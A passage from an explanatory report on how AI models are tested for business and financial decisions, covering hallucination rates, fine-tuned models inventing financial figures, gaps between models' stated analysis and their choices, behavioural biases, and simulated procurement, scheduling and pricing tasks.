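| Questions it failed to get right | about 57% |

A hallucination rate is therefore nearly meaningless unless it comes with both its denominator and a description of the questions. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, gave a hallucination rate of 2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that it had shown 4.2% a few hours earlier. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also fallen, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of performance. OpenAI's figure of 2% for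 GPT-6 Astra and an outside figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra could both be correct, but a buyer can't compare them.

For a decision, the error penalty matters more than any of these rates. Claude Fable 5.2 gives 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones per hundred questions, so it scores above a program that always abstains if the penalty for an error is less than about six and a half times the reward for a right answer. At a penalty of nine times the reward, it would score below zero unless the higher penalty made it more cautious.

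The ranking of two models can also depend on the penalty for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5 on the older question set. The newer model had higher accuracy (67.2% against 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). It gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per hundred questions, so the two models tied on the index. At a penalty of 3, the older model would have led by more than three points.

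Even with a search tool, a model needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues point out that it has to understand the acronyms in a question before it can look anything up. A model that mistakes PGGB for an investment fund will search for a fund. A model also has to recognise when it doesn't know something, or it won't search at all.

### Figures that the document does not contain

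A model given a document doesn't need to rely on memory, but it can still add figures that aren't in the document. Li and Liu (2026) studied this in summaries of financial text in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*. They fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, by training it further on specialised examples. One version received about 1,000 examples of financial writing. Another also received about 500 questions and answers on finance and 2,000 calculation exercises.

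The original model and the two fine-tuned versions each summarised the same 240 passages, 160 of them artificial and 80 from 10-K filings, the annual reports that American listed companies submit to the regulator. Half of the passages contained no absolute amounts, though some had percentages. Any sum of money in a summary of these passages had to be invented.

Li and Liu sort invented content into three levels according to what it takes to detect it.

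| Level | Example | How a checker can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | Search for currency signs next to numbers and compare with the source |
| Covert-explicit | "3.3 billion", with no currency | Extract every quantity and look for it in the source |
| Covert-implicit | "maintained stable debt levels" | Work out what the sentence claims and compare that with the source |

The levels rank errors by how hard they are to detect, not by how much harm they cause. A lender could lose more from a false assurance that debt is stable than from an invented revenue figure, but simple software would catch only the invented figure.

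The next table gives the share of summaries that the researchers' software flagged at each level.

| Level and passages | Original model | Trained on financial writing | Trained on writing, questions and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt, all passages | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Overt, no amounts in the passage | 0.8% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Overt, amounts in the passage | 11.7% | 69.2% | 91.7% |
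| Covert-explicit, all passages | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit, all passages | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 98% instead of 90.8% for the last model, but its tables agree on 90.8%.)

The software sometimes counted an amount such as "$X million" as invented when the original model had correctly copied it from a real filing. These false alarms explain most of the 11.7%. Similarly, most of the 17.9% comes from faithful paraphrases such as "remained stable". Li and Liu put the original model's true rates near zero. The same fault may inflate the figures for the fine-tuned versions, and it makes the bottom row, which covers the errors that are hardest to detect, almost useless for comparing models.

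The second row doesn't have this problem, because those passages had no amounts to copy. It also shows the greatest contrast. The original model produced one borderline case in 120 summaries, while both fine-tuned versions invented sums of money in at least nine summaries out of ten.

### Why training on financial text made it worse

One of the real passages, from a filing by the chipmaker Nvidia, stated that data centre revenue had risen by 142% but gave no amounts. The original model repeated the 142% and the reasons for the growth. The version trained on financial writing reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, an operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a decline in operating income. An investor who read only that summary would have thought a fast-growing business was having a mediocre year.

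Most of those figures were stock phrases. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of this version's summaries, whatever the passage was about, and "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37%. The version with added calculation exercises had its own stock phrases, and put "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries.

Li and Liu call this template injection. They attribute it to training examples that taught the model to include revenue, growth and cash flow in a financial summary, but not to leave these items out when the source lacks them. The fine-tuned versions filled in the expected items instead of just shortening the text, as the original model had done.

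Training on financial writing made the model more fluent but less competent, so a company judging by tone and layout would have chosen the new version. On the researchers' automatic five-point scale, the training raised the score for extracting key points from 3.8 to 4.9 and the score for listing risk factors from 3.6 to 4.4, but lowered the score for summaries from 4.7 to 1.6. Each task had only ten samples, but the fall in the summary score is large and agrees with the main test.

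Li and Liu also conclude that the calculation exercises made invention worse, but the evidence for that is weaker. The overt rate rose from 82.5% to 90.8%, but the amount of training more than tripled at the same time. To separate the two effects, they trained a further version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its overt rate was 64.6%, which they take as proof that the type of example matters and the quantity doesn't. But this version got stuck repeating one sentence in all 27 artificial passages they checked for the problem, which left it little room to invent anything. Its rate is therefore artificially low, and the 26-point gap is too large. On passages without amounts, the version with calculation exercises invented sums slightly less often than the version trained on writing alone.

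These findings come from one small model and one inexpensive fine-tuning method, so they don't establish that every specialised financial model invents figures. A company that uses a large general model without fine-tuning may never have this problem. Buyers of a specialised model should still test it on documents that lack the expected figures.

The same precaution applies to missing documents. If an attachment fails to upload or a search returns an empty page, the only right response to a question about it is to say that the document is missing. A model that merely completes the expected form of an answer will produce a revenue figure anyway. Users can easily test for this by removing a page from a report and asking for a number that was on it.

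### Arithmetic

Li and Liu tested calculation separately, with 50 financial problems that the model had to answer with only a number. The original model got none right, even with a tolerance of 1%. A version trained only on calculation exercises was within 1% on 32% of the problems and exactly right on 6%.

They conclude that weak arithmetic was not the main cause of the invented figures. A model that misses two thirds of the problems is poor evidence for that. The summaries are better evidence, because copying "142%" from a passage requires no arithmetic, and the original model copied it correctly even though it couldn't calculate at all.

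Older financial benchmarks such as FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA test whether models can calculate ratios and trends from supplied data. Li and Liu object that such tasks mostly assume the model should give a number. A model can learn to do well on them without learning to decline to answer when the data are missing.

A calculator prevents arithmetic errors but not errors in choosing the inputs. It would correctly compute a 25% fall in Northgate's late deliveries but would not correct the mistake in the purchasing memo. Supplying the right figures doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When the passage contained amounts, the overt rate fell from 97% to 69% for the version trained on financial writing but stayed at about 90% for the version with calculation exercises.

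Newer tests combine reading, choosing inputs and calculating. In Artificial Analysis' AA-AnalystAgent, for example, models use spreadsheets and documents to answer the quantitative questions that a business analyst would get. This is closer to real work, but a wrong final number could come from an error in any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one.

### When recall looks like forecasting

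Tests that use past economic data can also overstate a model's forecasting ability, because its training data may include the outcomes. Suppose an investor asks a current model to forecast inflation in 2023 from data up to the end of 2022, then compares the forecast with what happened. The 2023 figures were probably in the model's pretraining data. An instruction to ignore everything after 2022 doesn't remove them from its parameters, so an excellent forecast may simply reproduce them. The same problem arises when an investor uses a model to generate a trading strategy and tests it on old share prices.

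A fair test uses events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. A model with real skill should make errors about as large just after the cutoff as just before it, while a model that relied on memory should make much larger errors after it.

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) tested the economic judgement of 15 models on 885 propositions about subjects such as trade, taxes and financial regulation. Panels of leading academic economists had voted on these propositions between 2011 and January 2026. For each proposition, the models chose one of five responses, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and stated their confidence. An answer counted as correct if it matched the economists' most common vote.

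Gürdal and Torul compared propositions from the 18 months before each model's cutoff with those from the 18 months after. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.21 points on the five-point scale just after its cutoff, which suggests that part of its earlier success was recall. Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant change, but a test with few propositions can easily miss a real jump, and Gürdal and Torul don't treat the result as proof that the model was reasoning.

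Both models were long out of date by 2026. This is hard to avoid because hardly any test propositions date from after a new model's cutoff, and by the time researchers can run a convincing test, most users have moved on to something else. Gürdal and Torul also cite earlier studies, by Bybee and by Lin and colleagues, of models' macroeconomic forecasts. The forecasts looked plausible for periods that the training text covered, but the models were less disciplined than professional forecasters in incorporating new information.

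### Agreement with economists

Across all propositions, the share of answers that matched the economist panels' most common vote ranged from 45% for Grok 4.1 to 65% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The average economist on the panels matched that vote 52% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models did better than the average expert. The study measures agreement with the profession, so a higher score doesn't make a model a better economist. Someone who always repeats the majority view will outscore every dissenter, including those who turn out to be right, and for many of the propositions nobody knows the true answer.

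The rates also understate how close the models came to the panel's most common vote. The models chose "strongly agree" in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the economists, so they could almost never match a panel that most often voted "strongly agree". Most models were within one step of the most common vote at least 85% of the time.

Models matched the economists' most common vote less often on propositions from after 2019. Gürdal and Torul found that when they controlled for disagreement among the economists, the effect of the year shrank by about 74% and was no longer significant. They take this as a sign that models depend on a settled consensus in their training text. But some of the effect of disagreement comes from the scoring method. If 40% of a panel agree and 35% are uncertain, the most common vote is close to arbitrary, and an excellent economist would often miss it too.

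The confidence figures are more useful for someone who wants advice. Expected calibration error, a standard measure of calibration, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each group, weighted by group size. GPT-5.2 had an error of 0.06, while Grok 4.1, with an average stated confidence of 84% and a match rate of 45%, had an error of 0.39. The economists' error was 0.22, higher than that of 13 of the 15 models.

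Those averages overstate performance on contested questions because they come mostly from settled ones. On the most contested groups of questions, many of them in finance and macroeconomics, the match rate fell below 40% while stated confidence stayed high. Confidence also varied too little to be of much help in deciding which claims to check. The largest average difference in confidence between a model's matching and non-matching answers was 0.57 points on a ten-point scale, and for Claude 3 Haiku it was 0.01. Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 were exceptions, since their answers matched more often when their confidence was higher.

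Gürdal and Torul asked each question once, with one wording, and most models answered without extended reasoning. Their results may therefore understate what the same models could do with more time or a search tool.

### From accurate facts to a sound choice

A purchase or an investment usually depends on several facts. Claude Fable 5.2's answers on AA-Omniscience are right roughly 87% of the time. At that rate, if errors are independent, a comparison that needs five facts has all five right only about half the time. This estimate is pessimistic, because real questions are mostly easier than those in the test and search helps. But a buyer who reads "87% right" may well expect a sound comparison 87% of the time.

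But an error doesn't always change the choice. If the memo overstates Halden's price by 2% and Halden is 20% cheaper than the alternative, the manager still picks the right supplier, though the same error can reverse the decision when the two offers are 1% apart. A test of isolated questions contains no offers to compare, so its error rate can't be converted into money lost.

Omissions are a separate problem, because a model can lower its hallucination rate by writing less. A summary of a supply contract can be true in every sentence and still leave out the clause that lets the supplier raise its price. Li and Liu's repetitive version had a lower rate of overt hallucination than the other fine-tuned models partly because it left out much of what it was supposed to summarise. Among leading models, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on a test of software questions because it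 was more likely to leave out key facts.

Some newer tests judge the whole document. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every requirement. This is closer to how a client would judge a memo, since one important false figure can make the rest worthless. The benchmark grades only the document, not what the client or the model does next.

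## Tests that compare what a model explains with what it chooses

The purchasing memo that showed Halden to be more punctual but recommended Northgate would pass a test of factual accuracy, because all its figures are right. Researchers measure how often models contradict their own analysis in this way by asking the same model for an explanation and a choice, and scoring the two separately. Several of them call the difference between the scores the knowing-doing gap. "Knowing" here means only that the model answers a question correctly, whatever goes on inside it.

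### Defining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from game theory, psychology and literature. The concepts included Pareto optimality (a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing) and the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with a project because of money already spent). Each model first defined the concept. It then had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example under set conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. In game theory, a model might have to invent a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy, meaning one that is better than the player's other options whatever the other players do.

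| Task | Published error rate | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the concept | – | about 6% | about 94% |
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 28% | about 72% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% | 60% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% | 60% |

The lower three rows cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly. In one strange failure, GPT-4o correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but when asked for a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it answered 4.

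Mancoridis and colleagues use these results to argue against testing models with exams written for people. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone, because a person can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. A model may be wrong in ways that people never are, so it could answer the keystone questions correctly and still misapply the concept. On this view, a model's high score on an economics exam predicts a high score on more exam questions, but not sound use of economics.

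### How to read the error rates

The classification rate of 0.55 means that models got about 27.5% of the examples wrong. Tossing a coin to answer yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers to make chance equal to 1. The doubled rate shows that the models were more than halfway from a perfect score to chance, but the rates for producing and editing examples weren't scaled this way. A reader comparing the three rates could easily conclude that classifying was the hardest task, when models got more of those answers right than of the others. Halving all three rates would also be misleading, because it would make the models look better at producing and editing examples than they were.

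The lack of a human comparison is a bigger problem. Students often memorise a definition for an exam and can't use it afterwards, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in people too. If people who defined the concepts correctly got, say, 35% of the edits wrong, the models' 40% would be unremarkable.

Mancoridis and colleagues concluded that the tasks weren't simply too hard, citing mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. These mistakes show that some failures are peculiar to models, but not how many. They also tried a stricter entry test, in which a model had to define a concept and classify up to four examples correctly to pass. Later performance improved only modestly. This partly answers the complaint that a definition alone proves little, but it doesn't provide a human score for comparison.

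Some of the labels are also open to dispute. For the psychological biases, the researchers hired behavioural scientists to label 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Deciding whether a post shows a particular bias requires judgement, whereas a computer can check whether a strategy is dominant.

One of the paper's tests uses no outside labels. A model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it fitted. The raw rate of self-contradiction was about 32% for GPT-4o and about 2% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. But DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of the edits wrong in the main test, compared with 35% for GPT-4o, so a model can be consistent and still misapply a concept.

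### Choosing among options of unknown value

Classifying an example of a sunk cost is a different task from deciding whether to abandon a failing project. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested models' choices with a multi-armed bandit problem. The model is shown a row of buttons. Each gives a random reward around an average that the model doesn't know, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much as it can. A buyer deciding whether to reorder from a good supplier or try an unknown one faces the same problem, because the familiar option gives a predictable result and the new one gives information.

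A standard method, the upper confidence bound algorithm, gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average payoff so far + c × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, n is the number of presses of that button, and c sets how much weight uncertainty gets. With c = 1 and 20 presses in all, a button with an average of 0.5 after 15 presses scores about 0.95, while one with an average of 0.3 after 5 presses scores about 1.07. The algorithm presses the second button because its average is less certain. It presses any untried button before returning to one it has already tried.

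The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted the "knowing" as correct if the model's calculation gave the highest score to the button with the highest true score. For the "doing", they sorted the presses into three groups: "best" if the model pressed the button with the highest score, "greedy" if it pressed the highest-scoring button among those already tried, and "other" for everything else.

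The calculation was right in 87% of cases. In those cases, the model made the greedy press 58% of the time and the best press only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%, so these figures are approximate.) A greedy press can differ from the best one only while the top-scoring button is untried. So in most of these cases, the model correctly worked out that it should try a new button and then pressed a familiar one.

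The "best" press is the one the algorithm would choose, which isn't always the most profitable. With 20 buttons, the two larger Gemma models lost less than the algorithm over 50 presses. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game, because the algorithm spends much of it trying buttons and has little time left to benefit. The result is therefore better evidence that the model didn't follow its own calculation than that it lost money as a result.

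A weaker model may fail mainly at the reasoning, before it reaches the choice. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a simpler version with three buttons and the scores already in the prompt. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model, reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and acted correctly in 41.6% of those.

### What further training changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on reasoning the models had written themselves, rewarding the reasoning and choices that led to higher payoffs. This lowered regret, the difference between the result of the best available choice and the result of the choice made. The smallest model tried fewer of the buttons at first, but after longer training the share it tried was about 12 percentage points higher than before training.

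A bonus during training for pressing untried buttons worked better and raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Training on recorded games played by the algorithm brought the smallest model close to the algorithm's results. Both findings concern exploration and losses, and the 87% and 21% come from the 27-billion-parameter model, which the researchers didn't train. The experiment therefore doesn't directly show how much more often a trained model acts on a correct calculation.

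The most informative change, which required no training, was to make the models press every button once at the start. The largest model then nearly matched the algorithm. It could choose well among options it had information about, but it didn't gather that information on its own. A company could apply the same rule to a purchasing agent by requiring it to place a trial order with every approved supplier.

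### Irrelevant pictures and a risky investment

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) measured models' beliefs and choices separately in an investment game. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, each played 100 rounds of six decisions. Each time, the model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that gained or lost $10. A "good" stock gained 75% of the time and a "bad" one 25%. The model wasn't told which kind it had, but it saw the stock's result after each choice and then estimated the probability that the stock was good.

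There is a correct answer to that question. If the stock has gained k times in n decisions, the probability is

1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

The probability that the stock is good is 75% after one gain and 90% after two gains in a row. If this probability is p, the stock's expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 80%. An investor who wants the highest expected payoff should therefore buy the bond after one gain and the stock after two.

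Before each choice, Zheng showed the models a picture, such as one of a marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and asked what memories it brought to mind. Zheng told the models that the picture had nothing to do with the investment, but they still chose the stock less than 40% of the time after the most negative pictures and about 52% of the time after the most positive. Zheng's headline effect is 16.8 percentage points, calculated by sorting the pictures into ten groups by mood and multiplying the average effect of moving up one group, 1.68 points, by ten. But moving from the lowest group to the highest takes only nine steps, which gives an effect of about 15 points.

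One step up in mood changed the model's stated probabilities by 0.03 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and on average they were within one percentage point of the correct value. An investor who checked only the model's estimate of the stock would have found nothing wrong.

The order of the questions explains some of this contrast. In the main experiment, the model chose soon after seeing the picture but estimated the probability only after seeing the stock's result. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, the picture also had a small but statistically significant effect on the estimate. Irrelevant material can therefore affect the model's beliefs, although the effect on its choices was much larger.

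The models bought the stock far more often than their own probabilities justified, even when Zheng removed the pictures, renamed the assets "Asset 1" and "Asset 2", or told them to base the choice only on their stated probability. They may not have calculated the cutoff for buying the stock. A model that correctly puts the probability at 75% still has to work out that the cutoff is 80%, and the prompt allowed it to reply only "stock" or "bond". A taste for risk could justify some purchases below the cutoff, but a stable one wouldn't change when the model was shown a picture of a football match.

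Further training could shift choices in a similar way. Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o mini on positive or negative invented text. The copy trained on positive financial news chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for the copy trained on negative news. Restaurant reviews also had an effect, though a smaller one (51% against 42%), despite having no connection with investing. The two copies trained on financial news rated the same real headlines differently, with averages of 0.20 and −0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1. A bank that trains a model on its own optimistic marketing could tilt the model's advice even if the marketing contains no false statements about any share.

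### Biases in beliefs and in preferences

Psychologists have long used short questions to find systematic errors in human judgement. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 such questions to 12 models, 100 times each. Ten questions tested beliefs, such as whether the model takes sample size into account. Six tested preferences, mostly about risk and reward. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake that most people make) or other.

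One preference question has two parts. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both parts offer the same final outcomes, a sure $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people still choose the sure gain in the first part and gamble in the second.

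| Model | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) | Preference questions with mostly human-like mistakes (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

These were the largest models of their generation. Smaller and older ones did worse on beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave mostly rational answers to five questions and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Smaller and older models did better on preferences, where Claude 2 made the human mistake on one question, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku on three, and Claude 3 Opus on four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings teaches models human preferences, but they didn't test this.

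A company could therefore get a correct forecast from such a model but a recommendation that depends on whether the prompt describes an outcome as a gain or a loss. The belief and preference questions concerned different problems, so this isn't quite a gap between explanation and choice. The scoring is also narrow. A model that gambled in both parts of the question above would be consistent, but the researchers would count its answer as "other" because their rational investor avoids risk.

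They also tried to correct the biases. A single sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs, though the second increase could be due to chance. On three questions about risk, they added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which didn't help. When they instead added an accurate summary of the classic findings on human bias and told the models to avoid those mistakes, the models made them more often, and rational answers fell by about 29 points.

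All twelve models are from 2024 or earlier, and the trend in preferences may not have continued. Zheng compared GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model, on lotteries and on riskless problems that required the same calculation. GPT-4o made similar errors on both, which suggests that its apparent attitude to risk was partly bad arithmetic. The answers from o1 were close to the correct values on both.

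### Do strong reasoning models still show the gap?

Two papers from October 2026 use newer models, though neither tests investments or purchases. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, gave 18 systems descriptions of tasks in progress, including household errands in text games and customer service for an airline and a shop. They asked each system for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last step had succeeded. Seventeen picked an option from a list without writing any reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned before it answered.

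For the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions came in cases where the system had answered every factual question correctly, with GPT-6.1 the highest at 85%. These shares mostly reflect how often the systems got the facts right, so they are weak evidence that the gap between explaining and choosing widens as models improve. GPT-6.1 answered every factual question correctly in 94% of cases, so if that had no bearing on whether it acted correctly, 94% of its wrong actions would be in those cases. The next table compares how often the systems acted correctly when they got all the facts right and when they did not.

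| System | All facts right | Right action when all facts were right | Right action when a fact was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 90% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 83% | 68% |
| JEV, a fast commercial model | 83% | 79% | 62% |

Every model was more likely to act correctly when it had read the situation correctly, and GPT-6.1 followed a correct reading with a correct action most often. It still chose a wrong action after 10% of its correct readings, but even that figure overstates the problem. Li and colleagues calculated the consequences of each action in the three text games and found that many of GPT-6.1's supposed errors were as good as the expected answer. These made up 34% of its wrong actions after a correct reading in one game, 64% in another and 96% in the third. In customer service, most of its errors on cases that called for an operation came from replying to the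 customer or checking a record again instead of carrying out the operation. The answer key counts that caution as a mistake, but some companies would prefer it.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a smaller reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key and open a door. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and the value it placed on each position from its past moves. They define the gap as

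expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

with both values calculated under the model's estimated beliefs. The gap averaged 0.467 when they forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 afterwards. The estimated beliefs became less precise over the same period, so the moves didn't improve because the model had a sharper picture of the grid. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

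The size of that improvement is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. The gap could partly reflect errors in these rough estimates. Okcu and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning more directly by inserting a sentence into it claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model nearly always switched to that choice, unless it already strongly favoured its first. The written reasoning can therefore improve or worsen the decision.

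*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5.5's written plans for simulated laboratory work with its later decisions, and finds that the model mostly did what it had planned. The model lost points on 11 decisions that it had planned in full. It carried out nine of them as planned but went wrong in interpreting the results or writing the report, so checking only whether it followed its plan would have missed those nine.

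This result and the weaker effect of pictures on Zheng's GPT-5 models suggest that the gap is smaller in strong reasoning models but hasn't disappeared. Reasoning also costs more. GPT-6.1 cost about 70 times as much per case as JEV, so a company that automates thousands of small decisions has a reason to use the cheaper kind of model, which shows the larger gap.

### Missing ability, distraction or a fault in the test

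A model's choices can differ from its explanations because it lacks a skill that the choice requires, because irrelevant material distracts it, or because the test marks a good choice as bad. Li and colleagues built 1,200 cases to distinguish these causes. Each case has a numbered list of four rules, an instruction to apply the first rule whose condition holds, and a record of events that shows which conditions hold. The record also includes true but irrelevant facts. The researchers checked every combination to confirm that each case has exactly one right action, so a faulty answer key can't explain the errors.

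JEV answered nearly all the factual questions correctly, and when given just the facts, without the record, it chose the right action every time. But when it had to find the facts in the record and apply the rules in one step, it was right only 79% of the time, so it could do both tasks but didn't reliably combine them. Three other systems, including Cloudflare's model Clef, made mistakes even when given just the facts, so they also had trouble applying the rules.

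Irrelevant facts hurt some systems much more than others. Removing them raised Clef's accuracy by 33 points, to 92%, but JEV's by only 8. In about half of its errors, JEV skipped a rule that applied and used a later one that also applied. A purchasing agent that makes this error might grant a volume discount when an earlier rule bars the customer from any discount.

GPT-6.1 was right in 93% of these cases. Only 26 of its 86 errors (about 2% of all cases) came when it had answered all the relevant factual questions correctly. Most of the others were misreadings, which better records or a second reading might fix.

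Asking JEV about each fact separately and letting an ordinary program apply the rules raised accuracy to 99.6%. This works for a discount policy that a company can write down as rules, but it is less useful for open-ended work. In household tasks without explicit rules, giving JEV the relevant facts added only about 5 points, while telling it the next intermediate goal added 16. Choosing a strategy is more like the household tasks, because much of the difficulty is deciding what to aim for next. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) applies the same separation to a supply-chain simulation by grading a model's weekly beliefs separately from its orders.

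A model can answer questions about a customer's record correctly and still take the wrong action, even when the policy is explicit. Li and colleagues changed one field in customer-service records so that the policy required a different operation. JEV, Clef and two other models answered every question about the altered records correctly, but they switched to a different operation in only 22% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

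## Models managing simulated and real businesses

A mistake in running a shop can limit later decisions in a way that a mistake on one customer's record doesn't, because money tied up in unsold stock can't be spent on the next order. Several groups have therefore had models make long series of decisions and scored only the results, such as the profit made or the goods obtained for a budget. Some use small artificial markets in which the researchers can calculate the best decision. Others use a real shop, or a simulated one too complicated for that calculation.

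### Three tasks with a calculable best answer

Fish and colleagues built EconEvals around procurement, scheduling and pricing, with 100 periods for each. The agent starts each period in a new chat session with the same instructions, so it relies on a notebook that carries over and tools that return its earlier results.

In procurement, the agent has a budget and a list of deals, such as $2 for two units of product A and three of product B. It proposes a purchase plan and learns how many workers the plan would support. Products in the same category can replace one another, while products in different categories complement one another. The number of workers is

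(S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₖ)^(1/k)

where k is the number of categories. The S for each category is the number of units bought, with each unit multiplied by the product's effectiveness. With two categories, sums of 16 and 4 support 8 workers, and sums of 10 and 10 support 10. A plan that leaves out a category supports nobody. The agent sees the prices but not the formula or the effectiveness of any product.

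In scheduling, the agent assigns workers to tasks. Each worker has preferences among the tasks, and each task has a ranking of the workers, which could represent their suitability. An assignment has a conflict if a worker prefers another task to their current one and ranks higher for that task than the worker assigned to it. An assignment without conflicts always exists. After each attempt, the agent learns of a few conflicts, picked at random.

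In pricing, the agent sets prices and then sees sales and profits. Customers' sensitivity to price changes steadily or in a cycle, so a price that was right in period 20 may be wrong in period 60.

| Task | What the agent must discover | Easiest level | Hardest level | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | How effective each product is | 12 products | 100 products | Workers supported by the best plan proposed, relative to the best possible plan |
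| Scheduling | Who prefers what | 10 workers, 10 tasks | 50 workers, 50 tasks | Reduction in conflicts compared with a random assignment |
| Pricing | How demand responds to price, and how that changes | 1 product | 10 products | Profit in the last 50 periods, relative to the highest possible profit |

In procurement and pricing tasks, 100 minus the score is the regret, the percentage by which the agent's result falls short of the best one. A chatbot that scores 70 on an exam may be useful, but a purchasing agent with that score wastes 30% of what the budget could have achieved. Fish and colleagues suggest that in industries with thin margins, an agent may be worth using only if it consistently scores above 90 or 95.

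### What separated strong models from weak ones

Across the eight models tested, scores at the hardest level rose with release date by about 41 points a year in procurement, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest, averaged 99.6 in hard procurement and found the best possible plan in 8 of 12 cases. The scheduling scores varied much more.

| Model | Released | Hard scheduling score | Share of notes that discuss preferences | Average length of the longest preference lists |
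|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 90.5 | 73.5% | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 86.1 | 65.7% | 3.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 45.7 | 33.8% | 2.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 36.3 | 53.9% | 2.22 |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 19.8 | 55.5% | 2.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 16.1 | 30.5% | 2.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 10.9 | 73.5% | 1.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 3.2 | 59.4% | 1.72 |

GPT-4.1 wrote about preferences as often as GPT-5 did, yet its final assignments had only 11% fewer conflicts than random ones. Its notes contained shorter rankings, such as "worker 1 prefers task 10 to task 4", while the better models more often ranked three or more options. A manager who skimmed the notes to check whether the agent was considering preferences would have rated the two models equally.

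The weaker models also kept proposing assignments with conflicts that earlier feedback had revealed. At the hardest level, the rate of these repeated mistakes accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Gemini 3 Pro's advantage in pricing came from following the market. With a single product, its prices closely anticipated the changing conditions in 10 of 12 cases. GPT-5, the second-best model at that level, adapted far less well, and its notes focused on testing small changes to the current price.

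In procurement, the four reasoning models kept within the budget more often than the others and left less of it unspent. Newer reasoning models also tried more distinct plans, whereas the Gemma models in the bandit problem kept returning to familiar buttons. But the number of plans a model tried had no clear relationship with its score.

The scoring is lenient. The procurement score counts only the best of 100 plans, and the pricing score leaves out the first 50 periods, whereas a real manager pays for every bad order. However, the agents had only a plain prompt and a notebook, with no calculator, and a company would probably equip them better.

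### Textbook questions about rational choice

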